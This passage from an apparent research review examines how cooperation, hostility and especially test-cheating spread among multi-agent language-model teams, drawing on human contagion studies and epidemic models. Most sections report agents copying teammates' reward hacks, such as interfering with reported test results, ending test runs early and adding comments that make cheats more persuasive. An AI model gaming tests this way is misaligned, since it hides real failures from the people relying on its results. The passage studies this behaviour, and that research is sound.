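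Teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds with no seed, 62.2% with one seed and 95.6% with five. *Alignment Propagation*, a conference abstract on the same work by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, reports nearly identical results and takes its title from their name for the effect.

Some of the increase comes from the seed's own vote, which is one of five. To find out how much its arguments contributed, the researchers let it announce its vote but not give reasons. Cooperation was then 38%, so roughly two-thirds of the increase depended on the arguments. The share is slightly smaller when the comparison is with a seed trained on general reasoning problems, which raised cooperation to 41%. Adding more of those seeds did not raise it further. In both comparisons, what the cooperative seed said raised cooperation by more than 20 percentage points, an effect of persuasion, which requires no transfer of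 mood.

The seed's influence did not shrink in larger teams, although plain averaging predicts that it would. In teams of 10 and 15, a single seed raised cooperation from 40–60% to at least 98%. In teams of five, the result depended heavily on the story that framed the game. One seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the game was about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when it was about a trade war. Hsing and colleagues suggest that in a large team more members hear the argument and then repeat it. They ran each condition only five times, but these results are among the better evidence that one agent can shift a team by more than its share of the membership.

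The seeds' influence partly persisted after they were removed. The researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents in teams that had settled into a high level of cooperation. Cooperation fell from 93% to 64% in teams that had had one seed, and from 100% to 83% in teams that had had three. In the model of anchored moods, members return to their starting point once the stubborn member leaves, but these teams returned only partway. However, they may not have undergone a lasting change. The software had deleted the earlier discussions, but the remaining agents could still see how the previous round had turned out, and seeing that cooperation had succeeded gave them a reason to continue.

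The researchers also trained an uncooperative seed by the same method, which allows a fairer comparison of good and bad influence than the IBM games do. It reduced cooperation among Llama-3.1-8B agents from 62% to 13%, which is 79% of the maximum possible fall. In similar Llama teams, one cooperative seed raised cooperation from about 65% to 92%, and another, itself based on Llama, raised it from 63% to 97%. These increases are 77% and 92% of the maximum possible rise, so on this evidence bad influence does not spread more readily than good.

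Cooperation spread much less when agents met only in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulated world, 100 agents gather two resources and must trade to survive. Neutral agents completed 76% to 83% of their trades with cooperative seeds but only 30% to 38% of their trades with one another, close to the 35% they completed when there were no seeds. Trade between neutral agents clearly improved only when seeds made up half the population, and then mainly late in the simulation, when the completion rate reached 55%. Most neutral agents apparently traded successfully with a cooperative partner but did not carry the cooperation over to the next one.

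The most striking result from Sugarscape is that the trade success rate was 91.5% when every agent had the cooperative training and 21.6% when none did. This shows that the training carries over to a different game, but it does not measure spread, because neither population mixed trained and untrained agents.

### One disagreeable teammate

A deviant agent might even be useful, because agents that agree too quickly can settle on a poor idea, and a disagreeable teammate might force them to defend it. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested this in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, a larger study of personality prompts.

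In the main experiments, every team member's prompt described it as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and cold. The teams' tone changed sharply. In GPT-4o's coding teams, for example, disagreements rose from almost none to 45% of the questions, suggestions, disagreements and acknowledgements counted. Yet coding teams running on three of the four models completed about as much of their work as before. Research teams did worse, except those running on Claude. GPT-4o's research teams reached 3.5 intermediate goals on average instead of 10.5, as judged by a language model.

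Keluskar and colleagues explain the difference by noting that code must obey the rules of its programming language however rudely the team discusses it, whereas a research proposal has no such constraint. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as GPT-4o's research teams met 8.9 milestones when the agents were instead described as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. Hostile tone can therefore damage a team's work, but these experiments don't show whether it spreads, because every member had the same prompt.

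In a pilot, the researchers gave the disagreeable prompt to only one team member, in the first, second or third position. The table shows the average number of milestones.

| Team | No disagreeable member | One, in first position | One, in second position | One, in third position | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
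| Grok-3, coding | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

Keluskar and colleagues recommend using a disagreeable agent as a critic in the first position, where they say it can match or slightly exceed an ordinary team. The first position was the least harmful on average, but a team with one disagreeable member did not beat the ordinary team in any of the 18 comparisons, and in five it did worse than a team in which everyone was disagreeable. Across all six rows, teams averaged 12.4 milestones with no disagreeable member, 8.0 to 10.3 with one, and 8.4 when all were disagreeable.

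If these results hold up in larger experiments, they are a clear case of one member mattering more than the team's average would suggest. They would not show that its disposition had spread, because one agent that keeps rejecting proposals can delay a team whose other members are as cooperative as ever. To test for spread, the researchers would have to check whether the other members' messages also became more disagreeable, but the pilot measured only milestones.

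## Spread of cheating from one agent to its teammates

Cheating is easier to track than tone or disposition, because a submission either games the test or doesn't. Psychologists have also studied how cheating spreads among people. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) had a confederate cheat openly in front of a room of students and found that the students' reaction depended on whether he seemed to be one of them.

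### A cheat in front of students

The 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 and a sheet of 20 number puzzles. They had five minutes, too little time for anyone to finish, and could keep 50 cents for each puzzle they solved. In the control sessions, the experimenter checked their answers. In the other sessions, students counted their own correct answers, shredded the sheet and paid themselves, so they could lie with little risk. In some of these sessions, a hired actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full $10. He wore either a plain T-shirt, so students would take him for one of their own, or a T-shirt from the University of Pittsburgh, another university in the same city.

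Students who shredded their sheets reported over 50% more solved puzzles than students whose answers the experimenter checked. Seeing the apparent insider cheat raised the reported scores further, while seeing the outsider cheat lowered them, though they stayed above those in the control sessions. Of the 37 students who saw the insider cheat, nine (24%) claimed to have solved all 20 puzzles, as he had. Only one (4%) of the 28 who saw the outsider did so.

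Gino and colleagues used the T-shirts to separate three explanations. If seeing someone get away with cheating makes it look safer, cheating should rise whichever T-shirt the actor wears. If it reminds people of their own standards, cheating should fall with either T-shirt. If people learn what is normal from their own group, cheating should rise only when his T-shirt marks him as one of them, and the experiment found this third pattern. Emotional contagion would explain little of this, because the actor left smiling and wished everyone a wonderful day whichever T-shirt he wore, and catching his good mood would not by itself lead anyone to lie about a score.

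In a second experiment, with 92 students, the actor only asked whether it was OK to cheat, and the experimenter answered, "You can do whatever you want." Students who heard this exchange cheated less than students who didn't. Gino and colleagues concluded that the question had made students think about honesty. The evidence for this explanation has since weakened. It draws on an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzle, in which people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled books. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined repeats of that experiment by 25 laboratories and found that the Ten Commandments group reported solving 0.11 more puzzles than the books group.

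There is also a problem with the 2009 paper's data. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #135*, a page where the paper's coauthors record where its data came from, Ayal says that Gino took part in collecting the data, and Ariely says he does not know. Both say they never had the raw data and have no data that could be used to reproduce the results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after accusations of data fraud (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). She denies any academic misconduct (Byrne, 2025, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). This is a reason not to rely on the 2009 figures alone, though it does not show that they are wrong.

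Other research supports the general finding. Ayal cites a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall in which immoral behaviour by a member of people's own group encouraged more of it, provided it was not too extreme, while immoral behaviour by an outsider made people behave better. *The Contagion of Unethical Behavior and Social Learning* describes a fairly strong contagion effect across many studies of dishonesty, corruption, tax evasion and theft. People probably copy cheats from their own group, even if the true rates differ from 24% and 4%.

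### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design, predictions and analysis in writing before each one. The experiments used 20,111 agents on six commercial models, though about 80% ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The instructions in every condition forbade cheating on the tests.

The figures of 94% with an accepted cheat in view and 4% with only honest work in view appear to come from teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record over three rounds. They probably exaggerate the effect of the record, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Every entry came from a live teammate, and a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. If every agent had been equally likely to cheat in that round, about a fifth of the teams of 4 and almost none of the teams of 16 would have started with an entirely honest record.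 The teams whose records stayed honest had therefore probably been given problems on which agents seldom cheat anyway.

Later experimenters avoided this difficulty by planting the record. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
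| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is very large, but smaller than the jump from 4% to 94% suggests, especially in gpt-5.6-luna. Most of the effect comes from the first cheat, and two more add only 4 to 10 percentage points. Vaid pools ten comparisons and estimates that an accepted cheat multiplies the odds of cheating by 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197), which would raise a rate of 10% to 93%.

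One cheater also influenced agents much more than its share of the team would predict. In another experiment, the record showed unlabelled work from six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and 61 of 80 agents (76%) then cheated. An agent that matched its teammates' average would have cheated about one time in six. When all six teammates had submitted honest code that failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated. This is some of the strongest evidence that one member can outweigh the average, but it has an ordinary explanation, since one example is enough to reveal a trick even when the other five are honest.

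### What agents take from the record

To separate the effect of permission from that of a usable method, Vaid varied two signs of approval, the label on the cheat and a sentence stating that the team accepts any submission whose code passes the visible tests. The table combines several experiments on gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows from different experiments mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
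|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 6% |
| Cheat reviewed by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| Cheat with neither label nor acceptance sentence | 64% |
| The same, plus a chat message from the cheater endorsing it | 63% |
| Accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Accepted cheat, without the acceptance sentence | 81% |
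| Cheat with the acceptance sentence but no label | 88% |
| Accepted cheat with the acceptance sentence | 96% |

Showing agents a cheat without any sign of approval raised cheating from 6% to 64%, and adding both signs of approval, a label and a sentence, raised it to 96%. On this rough comparison, the example matters more than the approval. Removing only one of these signs had a modest effect, presumably because agents could infer from the remaining one that the cheat had worked. Across the experiments that compared labels, the odds of agents copying a cheat were about 22 times as high when it was accepted as when the same cheat was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and then overturned.

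The clearest evidence that agents cheat without permission is that they copied rejected cheats. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. When the software assigned the "rejected" label automatically, more than half of the agents copied the cheat. An agent can run the visible tests itself and confirm that a rejected cheat still passes them.

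The audit result is harder to interpret because the added line made two changes at once. It said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which withdrew the permission, and that the teammate had paid a penalty, which introduced a threat. Either change could have reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, provide separate evidence that threats matter. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing chatbot, which had to choose between cheap suppliers and much more expensive ones that met an environmental regulation. With a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12%. When the prompt added that the authorities had fined a peer company, compliance rose to 92% and 80% respectively. News that a peer had escaped an audit reduced compliance, but the effect was statistically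 significant in only two models. A peer's experience can therefore change an agent's behaviour even when, as in these messages, it doesn't show the agent how to do anything.

Vaid has similar evidence that permission contributes to cheating. The acceptance sentence, without an example to copy, led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Agents that copied an accepted cheat also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. One wrote that past records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". Vaid acknowledges that such statements are weak evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

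The method explanation does not require agents to copy a teammate's code exactly. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version. That experiment also tested the method alone by showing agents a working cheat as a snippet with no named author. Cheating rose only from 4 to 12 of 60 agents, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference. These results would count against both explanations, but the experimenters had probably written the snippet, because Vaid had not yet run the experiment that supplied cheats written by agents. In a later comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, and only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Agents may find code more convincing when it resembles their own, or the experimenters may simply have written clumsier cheats.

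An agent that sees accepted code may also conclude that the faulty test reflects a real requirement and that it misread the problem. A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. The code still worked and was still labelled "accepted", so some of the copying may have been an honest mistake, though the note might also have reminded agents of the rule. A header describing the record as purely informational reduced cheating in gpt-4.1 only from 86% to 80%. This small drop is a slight problem for the permission account, because the header should have made the record look less like guidance.

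### Whether mood plays a part

The label experiments indicate that mood explains little of the copying. Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the recorded response to it. A recorded rejection reduced copying. If a bad mood were driving the copying, a rejection should have increased it, since rejection is the more discouraging response.

The cheater's endorsement is the closest these experiments come to varying the cheater's manner. A colleague who recommends a trick adds enthusiasm to the example, as the actor did in some of the salary committees. With the endorsement, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. This counts against the prediction that forceful expression spreads more, but the test was limited. Agents saw only one message of support, and Vaid did not compare cheerful, angry and despairing versions of it.

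Pressure in a message can have a large effect in other settings. Okamoto and colleagues tested twelve purchasing chatbots. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the regulation had neutral wording and a small fine, each chatbot complied with the regulation no more than 9% of the time. The researchers suggest that models treat a deadline as a legitimate fact that overrides the rule. A deadline changes the situation as well as the tone, so this result can't show that the chatbots caught the employee's anxiety.

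Experiments on single agents raise a stronger objection. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B by subtracting a vector for "this task is going badly". Subtracting just the emotional part of that vector reduced cheating the most. Adding the full vector on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. A mood-like state can therefore push an agent to cheat even when it has no teammates. This might help explain why 14% of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although the failures also showed them that honest code would not pass.

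In a follow-up test, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B a business task with instructions that left it unclear whether the agent could open a competitor's finished work. Most of the agents that opened it did so after one rejection or none, and steering with the "going badly" vector had no effect. The researchers suggest that a distressed state matters when a model knowingly breaks a rule. If so, an agent that believes it has permission may cheat without being distressed. Distress could then help cause a team's first cheat, while permission and a working method could explain why teammates follow.

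Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations. The probe had learned to recognise when the model had read that cheating on the tests was permitted. Its scale ran from 0, for a model working alone, to 1, for a model with explicit permission. The model scored 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61) after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) after seeing the same cheat without labels.

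The first score supports the permission account, but the comparison provides little evidence about the label's effect. The intervals overlap, and if the two groups are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.18. The cheat by itself produced most of the shift. A model may already infer from a teammate's cheating that the team tolerates it. Or the probe may respond to any text about gaming tests. Running it on a record that contains both a cheat and an explicit prohibition would help to check this. The probe also measured permission, not emotion, so it can't show whether an emotion vector changed too. The label experiments mostly used a much stronger model, whose internal workings may differ.

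The evidence fits the idea that cheating spreads through permission and a usable method better than the idea that it spreads through mood. It does not show exactly how much permission and method each contribute, because an agent that sees an unlabelled cheat learns both how to do it and that a teammate thought it worth doing. The human experiment comes closer than the agent experiments to isolating the effect of a group norm, because anyone could see how to lie about a shredded sheet without the actor's example.

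### Cheating on the next problem

Vaid tested whether cheating carries over to new tasks by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When this problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

The agents' contexts still contained the first problem, the teammate's cheat and, in most cases, probably a cheat of their own, so what looks like a lasting change of disposition may be a response to that material. An agent could reuse the general idea of writing code to satisfy a faulty test, or infer that cheating was still acceptable. The same explanation could apply to Roth and colleagues' Wordle players, which almost always cheated again after their first cheat. Deleting either the teammate's cheat or the agent's own before the second problem would show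 which of them matters.

Vaid did cut the link in one experiment, where a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. Of the agents whose predecessors had seen a cheat accepted, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of the others. With 168 agents in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 percentage points, so the notes may have carried some influence or none. In the large networks Vaid built, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

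The notes passed on less than one might expect if summaries reliably preserved useful methods. An agent may have left out the trick because it seemed specific to the first problem, or because the rule-breaking didn't seem worth recording. Either way, the influence seems to have depended on the original conversation.

Another comparison tests whether agents cheated because they were continuing a character. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt. If agents were mainly trying to stay consistent with their past behaviour, their own cheat should have influenced them at least as much as a teammate's. They may copy a teammate more often because the teammate's example shows what someone else in the team regards as normal. Vaid did not run a version of the T-shirt comparison in which the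 same cheat was attributed to an agent from a rival team.

### Differences between models

Seeing an accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem, so its honesty was unlikely to be due to an inability to cheat.

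Another study, by researchers at Meta and Duke University, found that OpenAI's models resisted this kind of influence more than Anthropic's did, nearly the reverse of the pattern above. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models until they habitually cheated. One mainly interfered with how test results were reported, and the other mainly ended the test run early. The researchers then showed 3, 5 or 10 of these models' passing submissions to agents running on 14 other models. The submissions solved different problems from the one the new agent faced, so it could reuse the trick but not an answer.

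The table gives the share of submissions in which the new agent cheated, with the rate after 3 examples followed by the rate after 10.

| Model | Interfering with reported results | Ending the test early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5%, 84.9% | 18.0%, 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1%, 76.5% | 21.4%, 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2%, 40.9% | 8.8%, 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1%, 17.4% | 8.0%, 12.1% |
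| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8%, 3.8% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8%, 0.4% | 0.6%, 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.2% |

The first kind of cheat spread much more than the second. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the first looks like ordinary testing equipment that a coder might reuse, whereas the second has no apparent connection with solving the problem. Some agents may therefore have copied the first kind without realising that it was a cheat. That would be a failure of judgement and would not involve permission to break a rule or a bad mood.

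The two studies also set their agents different tasks. Vaid's instructions forbade cheating, and no honest solution could pass. Hu and colleagues' instructions did not forbid cheating, and they described the examples as solutions from the team's library that had passed the automated grader. Their problems could be solved honestly. The studies also tested different versions of each company's models, and neither supports a general ranking of companies.

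An agent may rarely copy a cheat because it refuses to, but also because it fails to notice the trick or cannot carry it out. Hu and colleagues found that most of the open models copied almost nothing. Some of these models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, are much weaker at coding than Claude or Gemini. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied each cheat at most 0.2% of the time.

Both models cheated more often when a cheating agent acted as planner and gave them written plans to implement. With the source that interfered with reporting, Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 16% of problems when it had one attempt, and on 41% when it could revise its code and the planner could revise the plan. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the figures were 13% and 37%. With an honest planner, neither model cheated. Their earlier record of almost no copying therefore did not reflect a general resistance to cheating. They may have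 needed explicit instructions for the trick, or they may have been more likely to follow a plan than an example.

GPT-5.5 seldom cheated at first, although it was probably able to. When its first attempt failed and it received the test results, it then cheated in 14.5% of cases after three examples of interference with reporting, and in 24.9% after ten. Failure might have produced something like the "going badly" state, or it might only have shown the agent that it needed another method. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

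Hu and colleagues' method of counting cheats could also hide some copying. They confirmed a cheat only if the submission passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter one that the trick could not fool, so an agent that copied the trick but also solved the problem correctly would count as honest. This is sensible if the aim is to count false passes, but a strong coder could pass on a cheat to its teammates without being counted.

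Agents apparently have much less use for a teammate's cheat when they can see honest code that works, which supports the method explanation. Hu and colleagues had a new agent combine the work of one cheating coder and three honest ones into a final submission. When none of the honest submissions passed the ordinary test, the agent often kept the cheat, especially if it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When at least one passed, almost none of the final submissions contained a confirmed cheat.

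### Copies of the same model

People in a team differ in how easily they follow a bad example. Even in the sessions with the apparent insider, about three-quarters of the students did not claim to have solved every puzzle. Agents that run on the same model differ only in their contexts and through random sampling, so a cheat that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the others.

Sharing a model can matter even when the average rate of copying is the same. Suppose each of ten people independently has a 50% chance of copying a cheat. All ten will copy it about once in a thousand cases. Now suppose that ten agents share a model that copies half of all cheats 95% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. The average is still 50%, but all ten agents will copy the cheat in about 30% of cases.

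Vaid's results sometimes reach these extremes. In one condition, all 84 agents running on gpt-5.6-luna copied the cheat, while in another, all 84 running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault. A team of only gpt-5.6-luna agents would have had no dissenter to slow the spread, whereas a deviant in a team of only Claude Opus 5.5 agents would have had no followers. Shared susceptibility can therefore protect or endanger a team, depending on the model and the cheat.

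*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a danger it calls "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same model fail at once on the same inputs. Adding more of these agents may give a false sense of security. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) notes that several agents can look like several safeguards while acting as one, and that copies of a model can lose their independence before they exchange any messages. A second copy that checks the first copy's work may fall for the same trick.

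The obvious remedy is to mix models, which differ considerably in how well they follow rules. Under the same basic conditions, the twelve models that Okamoto and colleagues tested complied between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. But their failures are not fully independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams shared the same flaws in code and similar biases in hiring decisions even when they combined several models.

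Which models a team uses matters more than how many companies made them. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different developers, but each copied the disguised cheat in more than half of its submissions, so combining them would have given a team little protection against it.

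## Spread along chains and networks

The damage stays small if one teammate copies a cheating agent and the copying stops there. How far cheating spreads depends on how readily agents pick it up, how soon they drop it, and how often they start without seeing another agent cheat. Epidemiologists model disease with the same three quantities, and researchers have applied their models to human emotions and, more recently, to cheating agents.

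### Contentment and discontent as infections

In SIS, the standard disease model, people are either susceptible or infected, and anyone who recovers can catch the disease again. In a related model, SIR, recovery brings immunity. Liu and colleagues note in their 2025 review that mathematicians applied disease models to rumours half a century ago, and that most models of how emotions spread through a population descend from SIS and SIR.

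In neither model can a person become gloomy without a gloomy contact. Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Emotions as infectious diseases in a large social network*, added spontaneous onset. In their version, a neutral person becomes discontent at a yearly rate of

a + β × n,

where a is the spontaneous rate, n is the number of discontent people the person is in contact with, and β is the extra rate that each of them adds. Discontent people return to neutral at a fixed rate, whoever their contacts are. Contentment works the same way, with its own rates.

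The data came from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 and records their friends, relatives, coworkers and neighbours. Participants answered 20 questions about their recent feelings at two examinations about three years apart. Hill and colleagues classed people as content if they reported four positive feelings, such as hope and enjoyment of life, on at least five days a week, and as discontent if their answers showed many depressive symptoms. About 63% were content, 9% were discontent and the rest were neutral.

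| Yearly rate | Discontent | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous onset | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Extra for each contact in the same state | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Return to neutral | 0.13 | 0.088 |

One discontent contact doubles a neutral person's estimated rate of becoming discontent, while one content contact raises the estimated rate of becoming content by only a ninth. Both contact effects are uncertain (0.04 ± 0.02 and 0.02 ± 0.01), and the difference between them could easily be chance, so this is only weak support for the prediction that bad spreads more than good.

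Contentment also lasts longer. Hill and colleagues estimate that the average episode lasts 10 years for contentment and 5 years for discontent. Multiplying these durations by the contact effects gives 0.2 for both emotions (0.02 × 10 and 0.04 × 5), so over a whole episode a person in either state converts roughly one in five neutral contacts. That person would need more than five such contacts to convert more than one person. At these rates neither emotion spreads explosively, and both would persist even without transmission because they keep arising spontaneously.

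These emotional states last for years, so the study provides little evidence about how a mood spreads in a half-hour meeting. It also did not assign people their friends. People tend to befriend others like themselves, and neighbours may lose their jobs at the same plant, so some of the apparent transmission may come from similarity or shared circumstances rather than influence. The distinction between spontaneous onset and transmission carries over best to agents, because cheating may become more common in a team with very little copying.

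### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues proved a threshold theorem for coding agents that learn from one another's submissions. Each agent sees some of the previous agent's passing submissions before it writes its own code. Only submissions that pass the ordinary test go on to the next agent. The theorem uses three quantities:

- k is the number of earlier submissions that each agent sees.
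- θ₁ is the chance that the agent submits a cheat when exactly one of those k submissions is a cheat.
- u₀ is the chance that the agent's submission passes without a confirmed cheat when none of the k is a cheat. This is roughly its honest success rate.

The reproduction factor is

R = k × θ₁ / u₀.

A small share of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. To derive the formula, suppose that a small share x of the submissions are cheats. An agent that sees k submissions has a chance of about kx of seeing one cheat, so a fraction of about kxθ₁ of its attempts produce another cheat. A fraction of about u₀ of its attempts pass honestly. Cheats therefore make up about kxθ₁ / u₀ of the passing submissions that the next agent can see, which is R times x.

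In an invented example, agents see five submissions each, and one cheat among the five leads them to cheat 12% of the time. On hard problems, which they solve honestly 30% of the time, R is 5 × 0.12 / 0.3 = 2. A 1% share of cheats becomes about 2% after one hop and nearly 4% after two. On easier problems, which they solve honestly 80% of the time, R is 5 × 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the 1% share falls to about 0.24% after five hops. The agents are equally willing to copy a cheat in both cases, but on easier problems they produce more honest work, which dilutes the cheats.

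The approximation holds only while cheats are rare. In the hard example, the theorem guarantees growth of at least 50% per hop only until cheats reach about 2% of passing submissions. Even with R below 1, cheats could still spread if they start as a large share, since an agent that resists after seeing one cheat may cheat after seeing three.

The theorem also assumes that agents pick their examples at random, that they respond to a given number of cheats in the same way all along the chain, and that they never cheat without having seen a cheat. Vaid's agents break the last assumption, because many cheated with nothing to copy. The share of cheats in such a team cannot settle at zero, whatever the value of R, so a model with spontaneous onset, like that of Hill and colleagues, fits better.

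A cheat can also die out by chance. If an agent makes 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of producing a cheat, the chance that none does is about 36%. Hu and colleagues show that sustained spread becomes more certain as each agent makes more attempts, so a threshold above 1 is more worrying for a busy system than for a small one.

### Chains that outlast their source

Hu and colleagues then built chains of six agents that all ran on the same model. The agent they had trained to cheat supplied examples to the first of the six and then left. Each later agent learned only from the one before it.

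On the full set of 163 problems, honest submissions generally displaced the cheats. To see what happens when honest work is scarce, the researchers also ran chains using only problems that the model failed at least half the time when working alone. On these problems, the trick that interfered with reported results stayed common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agents, and persisted at falling rates in several others. The trick that ended the test run early became much more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro chains as it moved further from its source, whether agents saw 3, 5 or 10 examples.

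Early on, the cheat was usually a bare command to stop the program, but later agents built the command into otherwise normal code and added comments justifying it. Claude Opus 4.8 read only the comments and rated how convincing the justifications were, from 0 for none to 5 for something that might persuade a careful engineer. Justifications became more common and more persuasive over the six hops.

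The later version also spread more easily to other models. The table shows how often new agents cheated after seeing ten submissions, either from the original source or from the sixth agent in a Gemini 3.1 Pro chain.

| New agent's model | After the original source | After the sixth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.1% | 59.8% |
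| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

If agents copy well-explained cheats more often than unexplained ones, the explained versions will take over after a few hops, even if no agent tries to persuade the next one. The cheats would then become more persuasive as they spread, unlike a mood that fades as it passes from person to person.

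The reproduction factors fit this account. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the one visible cheat came with a justification, and below 1 when it did not. On the full set of problems, R was below 1 with or without a justification, as it was for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and in all these cases the cheating died down. But the researchers sorted existing cheats by whether they contained a justification, rather than adding comments to some copies of the same code and removing them from others. Justified cheats may also have been better disguised, which may explain part of the difference.

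The researchers also tested dilution directly by mixing correct solutions into the pool of submissions from which agents drew their examples. Using separately measured rates, the formula predicted that cheating would shift from growth to decline once these added solutions made up about 53% of the pool. Cheating grew with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains were free of cheats by the third hop. The formula predicted the turning point well, though the test covered only one model and one trick.

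### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

In a chain, each agent has one predecessor, but agents in a large organisation may see work from several colleagues at once. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. No submission carried an "accepted" label. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code, and the other 191 were ordinary agents.

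In networks whose honest agents stayed silent, 11% of ordinary agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Cheating evidently passed between neighbours, since 44% of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The planted cheater probably did not start all of the cheating. In a network with 191 ordinary agents, 11% is about 21 agents, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. The most likely trigger was seeing honest code fail the faulty test, which also led some agents to cheat in another of Vaid's experiments. Every network contained a planted cheater, so there is no way to tell how far cheating would have risen without one.

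None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, not even the planted cheater's neighbours. This was probably a different task that Vaid gave to four of the 12 networks, because each agent worked on only one problem, and four networks with 191 ordinary agents and four rounds would produce 3,056 submissions. If so, the result shows that the same kind of planted cheat can spread widely on one problem and not at all on another, but not whether cheating carries over from task to task. It also means that the rise from 11% to 30% comes from a single programming problem. If the 2% figure also counts agents on the second problem, it overstates the difference that a cheating neighbour makes.

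Vaid also varied the links between agents, comparing clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, with random networks, where they seldom were. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. Less spread would be expected in clusters, because many links lead back to agents that have already seen the cheat, but the experiment was too small to establish the difference.

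### A bias that nobody mentions

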